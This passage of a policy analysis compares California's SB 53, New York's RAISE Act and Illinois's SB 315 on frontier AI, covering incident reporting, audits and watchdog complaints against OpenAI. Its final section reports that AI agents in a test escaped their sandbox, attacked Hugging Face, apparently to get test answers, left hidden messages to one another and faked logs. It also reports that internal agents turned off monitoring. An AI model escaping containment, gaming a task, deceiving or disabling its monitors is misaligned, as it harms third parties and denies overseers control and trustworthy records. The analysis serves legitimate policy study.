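- "loss of control of a frontier model," again only if it leads to death or injury;
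- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If foreign spies stole the weights of the virus model, the company would not have to tell Cal OES until someone was hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. The second kind probably also requires harm that meets the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a novice used the model to infect 20 people, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident.

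Deception is the only kind of incident that can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. The exception for tests covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior," so if a model hid its actions from its developer during a test of its programming skill, the developer might have to report it. But the developer would first have to judge whether the episode had materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company that didn't want to report it could easily decide that it hadn't.

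Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident to Cal OES, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, although Cal OES has to review only developers' reports. The agency may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

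Cal OES can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's if the federal one is at least as strict, so a national system could replace this part of the law.

### Whistleblowers

A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In court, the employee need only show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

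The act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on a chatbot's payment system and discovers a falsified bioweapons test would not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

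"Illusion" seems too strong. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. The engineer could therefore report the falsified test under the general law. Those still exposed are employees outside safety roles who report a danger that breaks no law, and contractors, including the outside experts developers hire to test their models.

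### What the legislature removed

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a considerably stricter bill in July 2025 and lists the committee's own additions. Amendments in early September removed much of this.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
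| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last row shows the one change that made the law stricter, but other edits to the same definition made it less strict. The July version counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack," while the final version requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage would probably fall outside the definition if a criminal gang closely supervised the model.

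The committee's September analysis attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns" but does not record who asked for each one. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. CalChamber and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, these three thanked him for reducing the detail that developers would have to publish.

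The letter fits Winshell's account that lobbying by the tech industry weakened the bill, but it doesn't explain every change. The three groups complained that the bill focused too heavily on large companies and would miss small ones with powerful models, such as DeepSeek. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million did the opposite of what they argued for. The legislative record also doesn't make clear who insisted on dropping the audits.

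The three industry groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a fine, and they objected to having to justify redactions. The final act gives developers no such grace period and still requires them to explain their redactions.

Anthropic supported the bill. It told legislators that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It also noted that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and several rivals already did, so the company gave up relatively little by supporting it.

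The Assembly passed the final version 59–7 and the Senate agreed 29–8, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. SB 1047 had passed 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Removing the liability and audit provisions therefore won over some Assembly members but made almost no difference in the Senate.

California returned to audits in 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on independent AI verification. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors. A company that passes an audit can cite it if later sued over harm from its AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so neither restores the audit requirement removed from SB 53.

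### The first year

A developer can separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones, as OpenAI did in response to the law. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its frontier AI framework under the California act and which also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as a separate account of its safety practices, including those that "go beyond current legal requirements."

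The new framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control. It covers some in much more detail than others.

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability fairly concretely for cyberattacks and weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 for weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, so the chatbot with the virus problem would probably belong there. It reaches Tier 3 if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help.

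OpenAI also sets out three tiers for loss of control, but it calls most of them "exploratory." It sets none for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can better address by monitoring models after release. The framework doesn't link specific safeguards to tiers. OpenAI promises to use "appropriate" safeguards and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't quantify what is acceptable.

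The public learns much less from the state than from the companies. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES and the attorney general must each send the legislature and governor an annual report on what they have received, but both reports will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Because the act covers so few companies, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep readers from guessing which one had an incident.

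Enforcement will also depend on funding. Before the bill passed, legislative staff estimated that Cal OES might need a few million dollars a year for its new work, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). They expected the state's Justice Department to need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff to bring cases. A single major case against a frontier developer could easily cost more.

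### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a model with this rating deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

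OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it broke no promise. But the company decided what its own rule meant when it wanted to release a model and had the most to gain from a lenient reading. Under SB 53, a clarification that changed what the rule required would count as a modification, which OpenAI would have to publish and justify.

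In a second, broader complaint in September, the group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its new framework in May, but the safety reports for its next major releases (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September) assigned no risk tiers in any of the four categories.

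OpenAI said it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The complaint is weakest for the harmful manipulation category, because OpenAI never defined any tiers for it. SB 53 also doesn't treat manipulation as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI seems to have included it because of the European rules.

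On cyberattacks, OpenAI can point out that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable." It also published a cyber rating of "critical" for GPT-6 Astra under the older framework, which means the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own. That rating is close to Tier 3 in the newer document, so readers learned roughly how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was, even without the promised label.

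OpenAI's omission of loss of control is much harder to defend. The company states in its framework that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of this risk and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. The act separately requires a large developer to summarize the results of any catastrophic risk assessment made under its framework. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so results published under it couldn't cover this risk. If OpenAI assessed the risk, it should have summarized the results, and if it didn't, it failed to follow its own framework. The omission was also badly timed, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

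OpenAI may have other defenses. A safety report could include much of the same material under another heading, such as tests for deception. The framework also applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, and outsiders can't easily confirm that each of the three models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The preview might not count as a deployment if OpenAI shared it mainly so that others could evaluate it.

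The complaint about loss of control is credible on the evidence so far, and OpenAI's public reply doesn't answer it. Only a court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and only if the attorney general sued for a penalty.

Even then the fine would be small, and the publicity might do more harm. If a court counted one violation per model, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, or $12 million if the court counted each of the four categories separately. For a company that only just qualified as a large developer, with $500 million in revenue, the largest fine for one violation would be 0.2% of its annual revenue.

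### Holding companies to promises they write themselves

Both complaints concern rules that OpenAI wrote. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues more broadly that developers write the standards others judge them by, and that those standards are mostly inadequate.

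Holding developers to their own safety promises gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises that three outside virologists will test every model before release, and that it will withhold any model that helps novices complete more than half the steps toward growing a virus. A second company promises only "appropriate" testing "where practicable." If one virologist falls ill and the first company goes ahead with two, it has broken the law. The second company could skip outside experts altogether and probably not break the law, even if its model were more dangerous.

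Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that SB 53 provides only a "disclosure of intentions", while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. It also notes that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of the analysis's principles because it included mandatory audits and a ban on some releases.

The main defense of this approach is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. A test written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026, while a developer can revise its framework as soon as a better test appears. Ziosi and colleagues value the law mainly for the evidence it should produce. They call it a "critical first step" and accept that California will need stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports. One coauthor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's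 working group and has since joined Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of the approach.

SB 53 also somewhat limits how vague a framework can be. A developer can't leave out any of the ten topics, and it can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, even in voluntary documents. OpenAI could therefore be penalized for a false claim about its Preparedness Framework, although it could plead good faith. Because frameworks are public, customers, journalists and legislators can see which companies have promised very little. The Midas Project could bring its September complaint only because OpenAI had published specific tiers.

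A company watching the dispute might also conclude that it should publish fewer specifics. The qualified wording on tiers in OpenAI's framework offers some support for this worry, but the framework describes cyber and weapons capabilities quite specifically. One company's document is too little evidence to show that the law has made promises vaguer.

The flexibility argument is a good reason to let developers choose and update their tests, but a much weaker reason to let them avoid clear commitments. The state could leave the choice of tests to developers while requiring each one to name in its framework the tests it will use, the results that would stop a release, and where it will publish the outcome. No agency can demand this under the current act, because Cal OES can write rules only about which federal standards it will accept.

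In November 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations that would go further than SB 53. Under the proposals, the state, "not companies themselves," would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent safety testing would be mandatory throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

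## New York and Illinois adopt versions of the California law

New York enacted the country's second law on frontier models less than three months after California enacted SB 53. New York's legislature had acted first, passing the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on dangerous releases and fines at least ten times California's. Governor Kathy Hochul then got most of that replaced with California's text in negotiations. Illinois copied the same text in 2026 and added an annual audit, which legislators in California and New York had dropped.

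### What the New York legislature passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes followed with a Senate version later that month. In a memo, Bores said developers should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks.

Legislators dropped the audit requirement before the final vote, after concerns about its cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). They also dropped the whistleblower protections, most of which Bores's office thought New York's labor law already provided. Both houses passed the amended bill on June 12.

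The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains neither an audit requirement nor a whistleblower section. Some later accounts, including Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), nevertheless describe the audit requirement as part of the law New York first passed.

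The bill applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation for training such models. A frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computation. A cheaper model also counted if a developer spent more than $5 million on computation to make it by "knowledge distillation," which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one.

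Many developers use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their flagship models, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using it to copy ChatGPT. But the bill probably would not have covered a company that only distilled models. A developer that spent $6 million distilling one model would have had a frontier model under the bill, yet fallen $94 million short of the spending test. The distillation clause mattered mainly for the smaller models of companies the bill already covered.

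Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have deployed a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from criminal conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included most of a company's own use of a model, apart from developing and evaluating it.

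This ban resembled the one in SB 1047, but its penalties were easier to trigger. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek a fine only after harm or an imminent threat. New York's attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if the model had caused no harm.

Industry groups had criticized the bill in a May letter, the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). They argued that a "rigid pre-deployment framework" did not suit products that improve through rapid testing and refinement. They also objected to holding developers responsible when other people misused applications built on their models.

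The complaint about misuse was overstated, at least about the version that passed. A harm that someone else inflicted counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The bill also gave injured people no new right to sue.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors have unusual power over bills that the legislature has passed. By custom, the legislature holds a controversial bill until the governor asks for it. The governor can then offer to sign it in exchange for "chapter amendments," which legislators pass afterward as a separate bill. No law requires legislators to pass the amendments, but according to MultiState, no legislature has broken such an agreement. Hochul has made such changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any previous governor.

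Governor Kathy Hochul received the RAISE Act on December 9, 2025, and crossed out the original text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that her replacement copied SB 53 almost verbatim. AI companies had been urging New York to follow that law more closely. She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores, then running for Congress and facing attack ads from a pro-AI political group, negotiated a compromise that kept several provisions of the New York bill.

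In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Her objection had merit, because a company could not be sure in advance what a court would consider an "appropriate" safeguard or an "unreasonable" risk. But California's text, which lets developers set their own limits, is no more specific about how safe a model must be.

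On December 19, Hochul signed the June text unchanged, including the ban and the larger fines, on the understanding that legislators would replace it. They passed the replacement on March 11, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The June text was due to take effect 90 days after the first signing, on March 19, so on a literal reading it was in force for eight days. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

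| Provision | Passed in June 2025, signed that December | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models made by distillation | Included above $5 million in computation | No special rule |
| Dangerous releases | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
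| Casualties that make a harm count | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
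| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None |

The change from spending to revenue matters most for well-funded startups. A company might raise billions of dollars and spend $400 million training a frontier model while having almost no revenue. The June text would have applied all of its requirements to that company. The final law, like California's, requires only basic transparency reports and incident reports from it, with no fine for failing to provide them.

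New York kept its 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days. But it also accepted California's narrow list of critical safety incidents, and it will probably lose more information from the narrow list than it gains from the shorter deadline.

### The new office in New York

New York's most important addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Large developers must each pay a proportional share of the office's operating costs.

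The office can write rules to carry out the law, whereas Cal OES can make rules only about which federal standards it will accept. The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), lets the office consider new reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. The office could plausibly require developers to report stolen weights or name the tests they will use, which would fill two of the gaps in California's law. It would find it much harder to ban dangerous releases by rule, because legislators had just repealed such a ban.

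New York's wording is also slightly firmer in other places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, while Illinois requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A developer needs the New York office's agreement to send its summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months, but in California it can set its own reasonable schedule.

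A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's addresses, contacts and main owners, including anyone with a 5% stake if the company is private. This is registration rather than licensing, because the act doesn't let the office refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large developer.

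The filings could still be useful, because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and Illinois will keep a similar list. From 2027, outsiders will at least know which companies accept that the laws cover them, without relying on estimates of training compute.

### Illinois passes SB 315

Illinois legislators announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, as part of an eight-bill package. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to Airia (2026), a software vendor. Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the House voted only two weeks after the announcement and that Governor JB Pritzker said on the day of that vote that he would sign the bill. He signed it on July 6.

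Legislators had already been working on other versions, so the speed is a little misleading. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had first backed a stricter proposal that required child-protection plans for chatbots and reports of incidents involving children. Anthropic supported that proposal. Capitol News Illinois reports that Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 after negotiations among the main interested parties produced "recommendations and red lines."

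Most of SB 315 follows the other two laws. It takes its definitions from California's law, and its fines, 72-hour deadline and disclosure statements from New York's. Like California's law, it protects whistleblowers in safety roles and prevents cities from making their own rules for frontier models. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, but developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework.

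| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services office | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| General power to make rules | No | Yes | No |
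| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None | Safety staff |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules on incident reports. Illinois would also accept a federal substitute for the rest of its act, but only if it requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. A federal law that required only incident reports therefore could not substitute for the rest of the Illinois act.

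### Who audits and what they check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. A company that first qualifies as large after that has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

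The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

The auditor then writes a signed report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation, and recommends how to fix it. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

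State officials may not see much more of the report than the public does. The act gives the emergency management agency and the attorney general access to it "with redactions," although the act's public records section implies that they might hold an unredacted version. If a company redacted an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, officials might have to go to court to read it.

The September dispute over OpenAI's safety reports shows what an audit could add. The Midas Project could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed loss of control and left out the results, or had never assessed it. An auditor could ask for the records and would have to describe any material deviation from the framework.

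But the audit covers only one section of the act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor might still discover an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed its procedures for responding to incidents.

The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to hire an auditor or breaks its own framework, and an auditor's finding of noncompliance would be useful evidence in such a case. The finding doesn't automatically lead to a fine. The main immediate consequence for the developer would be having to publish it.

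### The argument over audits

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet objected to its audit requirement. According to NYU Stern, the three opposing groups argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

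Few people are ready to do the audits that the Illinois law requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for an auditor now, because the law's requirements will probably leave few candidates in the short term. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit or may lack the independence the act requires. The firm suggests that companies experienced in auditing cybersecurity or algorithms could develop the expertise by 2028.

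The shortage of auditors looks manageable because few developers are large enough to need an audit. If six companies qualified, Illinois would need six audits a year, which two or three competent firms could carry out. A similar profession has already had to grow in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act, which Cooley cites as a parallel, requires outside audits of the largest online platforms. Demand should rise further if companies keep the promise they made in the September 2026 accord with Trump to hire external auditors.

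But an audit firm with only three possible clients can't easily afford to lose one, and a developer unhappy with a harsh report can hire another firm the next year. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this. California's registration and independence rules for AI auditors don't take effect until 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin.

The lack of standards is a stronger objection. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but accountants developed those for financial statements, and AI safety frameworks have no equivalent. NYU Stern replies that the audit is limited enough to work anyway, because it checks whether a company kept its own promises, not whether its model is safe. For example, an auditor can check whether a company ran the four tests it promised without knowing how to assess bioweapons risk.

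That reply works only if the promises are specific. NYU Stern itself gives the example of a company that writes "we may also solicit external expert input." No auditor could find that the company had broken that promise, though the required assessment of internal controls would still give the auditor something to examine.

Some supporters think the law requires too little. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania calls transparency, testing and auditing "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability." NYU Stern wants other states to set standards for what an adequate framework must contain. The audit requirement seems worth having despite its limits, because a company's claim that it followed its framework is otherwise very hard to check.

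### Why the audit survived in Illinois

The delay until 2028 and the narrow scope made the audit easier to accept, but they don't fully explain why it survived. The audit in California's 2025 bill would have started even later, in 2030, and the one in New York's original bill would also have checked only compliance.

The politics had changed more than the proposal. In 2025, the audit was one of many new duties that legislators were asking developers to accept. By May 2026, California and New York had enacted the others, so most of SB 315 added little to what large developers already had to do. Industry lobbyists were urging Illinois to help create a "de facto" national standard, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). A company that wanted Illinois to copy the California model had a reason to tolerate the addition of an audit.

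The support of OpenAI and Anthropic probably mattered most. Trade groups had to argue that an audit was premature while two of the leading developers that would undergo one were willing to accept it. Anthropic had already supported a stricter bill, which made SB 315 look like a compromise. The bill probably would not have received a 110–0 vote if the whole industry had opposed it.

Illinois may also have had less to lose by antagonizing AI developers. Newsom had to consider the 32 leading AI companies in his state, and Hochul pressed her legislature to soften a bill it had already passed. Pritzker's state had no comparable cluster of frontier developers. The Springfield Business Journal reported that he blamed inaction in Washington on politicians "captive to special interests."

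### Related bills that stalled

At least five related bills in Illinois, Michigan and New York have stalled or given way to other measures. Three were in Illinois:

- SB 3312, an earlier bill with the same name as SB 315, went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Senate had passed SB 315 the day before.
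- HB 4705, Representative Daniel Didech's House version of the stricter proposal, combined audits with child-protection plans. It lost momentum when Edly-Allen, who had sponsored the Senate version, moved to SB 315.
- SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, took a very different approach. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 contains no such shield.

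Michigan's H.B. 4668, which would use developers' spending on computation to decide whom it covers, was still pending in 2026.

In New York, Gounardes has tried to bring back outside checks. His 2026 bill would amend the RAISE Act to add third-party verification that developers comply with their frameworks. It went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, and the New York State Assembly sent a companion bill to its Science and Technology Committee. Neither bill has become law.

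## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of the reporting laws

SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it confined the two models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without open internet access. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is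 Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. There are no reports of injuries.

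OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it showed the need for better monitoring of internal tests. The company says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before it that agents had already escaped. The state still has to prove these allegations.

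The outside evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack, and they published a report in late August. But OpenAI limited the investigation to events in the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it remains an open question "what OpenAI knew and when."

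### The facts under California's definition

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, and SB 53 recognizes four kinds.

| Kind of incident | What is known about the attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or modification, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Five datasets accessed, with no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
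| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Agents escaped OpenAI's control, but with no reported death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some of their logs, but the effect on catastrophic risk is disputed | Arguable |

The oddest result concerns loss of control. Hundreds of agents operated outside their developer's control for days, about as clear a case as anyone could expect, yet OpenAI did not have to report it. If the same agents had disabled a clinic's computers and one patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it. The difference is luck, since the failure at OpenAI would have been the same.

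The remaining requirement is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that they left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors it.

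The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that interpretation of the exception is too broad. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably meets this condition.

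The last condition is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk," which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They argue that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm somewhat. But SB 53 lists evading a developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The agents did both, and OpenAI says it didn't notice until the victim complained. Filing a report takes very little work, so a cautious company would have filed one, but a company that preferred not to would have a respectable legal argument.

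Cal OES took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its homeland security division, said the attack "did not meet the threshold." A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the legislature never meant the law to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Neither of them said which condition the attack failed to meet. The absence of any injury rules out three of the four kinds of incident, so Snow presumably thought the attack either did not involve deception or did not demonstrate enough catastrophic risk. He spoke about two weeks before the METR report, so he may not have known about the falsified logs.

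A disclosure OpenAI made in October raises the same question. The company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This apparently happened outside any test, but OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the agents' conduct was deceptive and how much it had increased catastrophic risk.

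Even a mandatory report would have told the state little. Besides the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, it has to state only whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would actually want to know:

- how hard the sandbox was to escape;
- whether the instructions put strong pressure on the models to succeed at any cost;
- how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack;
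- whether it had seen similar incidents before.

SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to answer any of these questions in its incident report.

An attack in July could also have appeared that fall in one of the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to Cal OES. But a developer has to summarize only the assessments it has made, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty, without minimum standards for the assessments, rewards a company for doing fewer or less rigorous ones.

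Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It might have, because the bill counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident and did not require deception or an injury. However, the incident still had to increase the risk of a critical harm.

### The same facts in New York, Illinois and Europe

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July. If they had been, the answer would have been the same, because all three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. Only the deadline would have differed. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on July 20, it would have had until August 4 to tell California but only until July 23 to tell New York and Illinois.

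New York is better placed to fix the problem because its new office can write rules to get more information from developers. In Illinois, an auditor might help after 2028. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. An auditor with access to company records could check a claim like that if the policies were part of the developer's published framework, but would probably do so months after the event and mainly to judge compliance.

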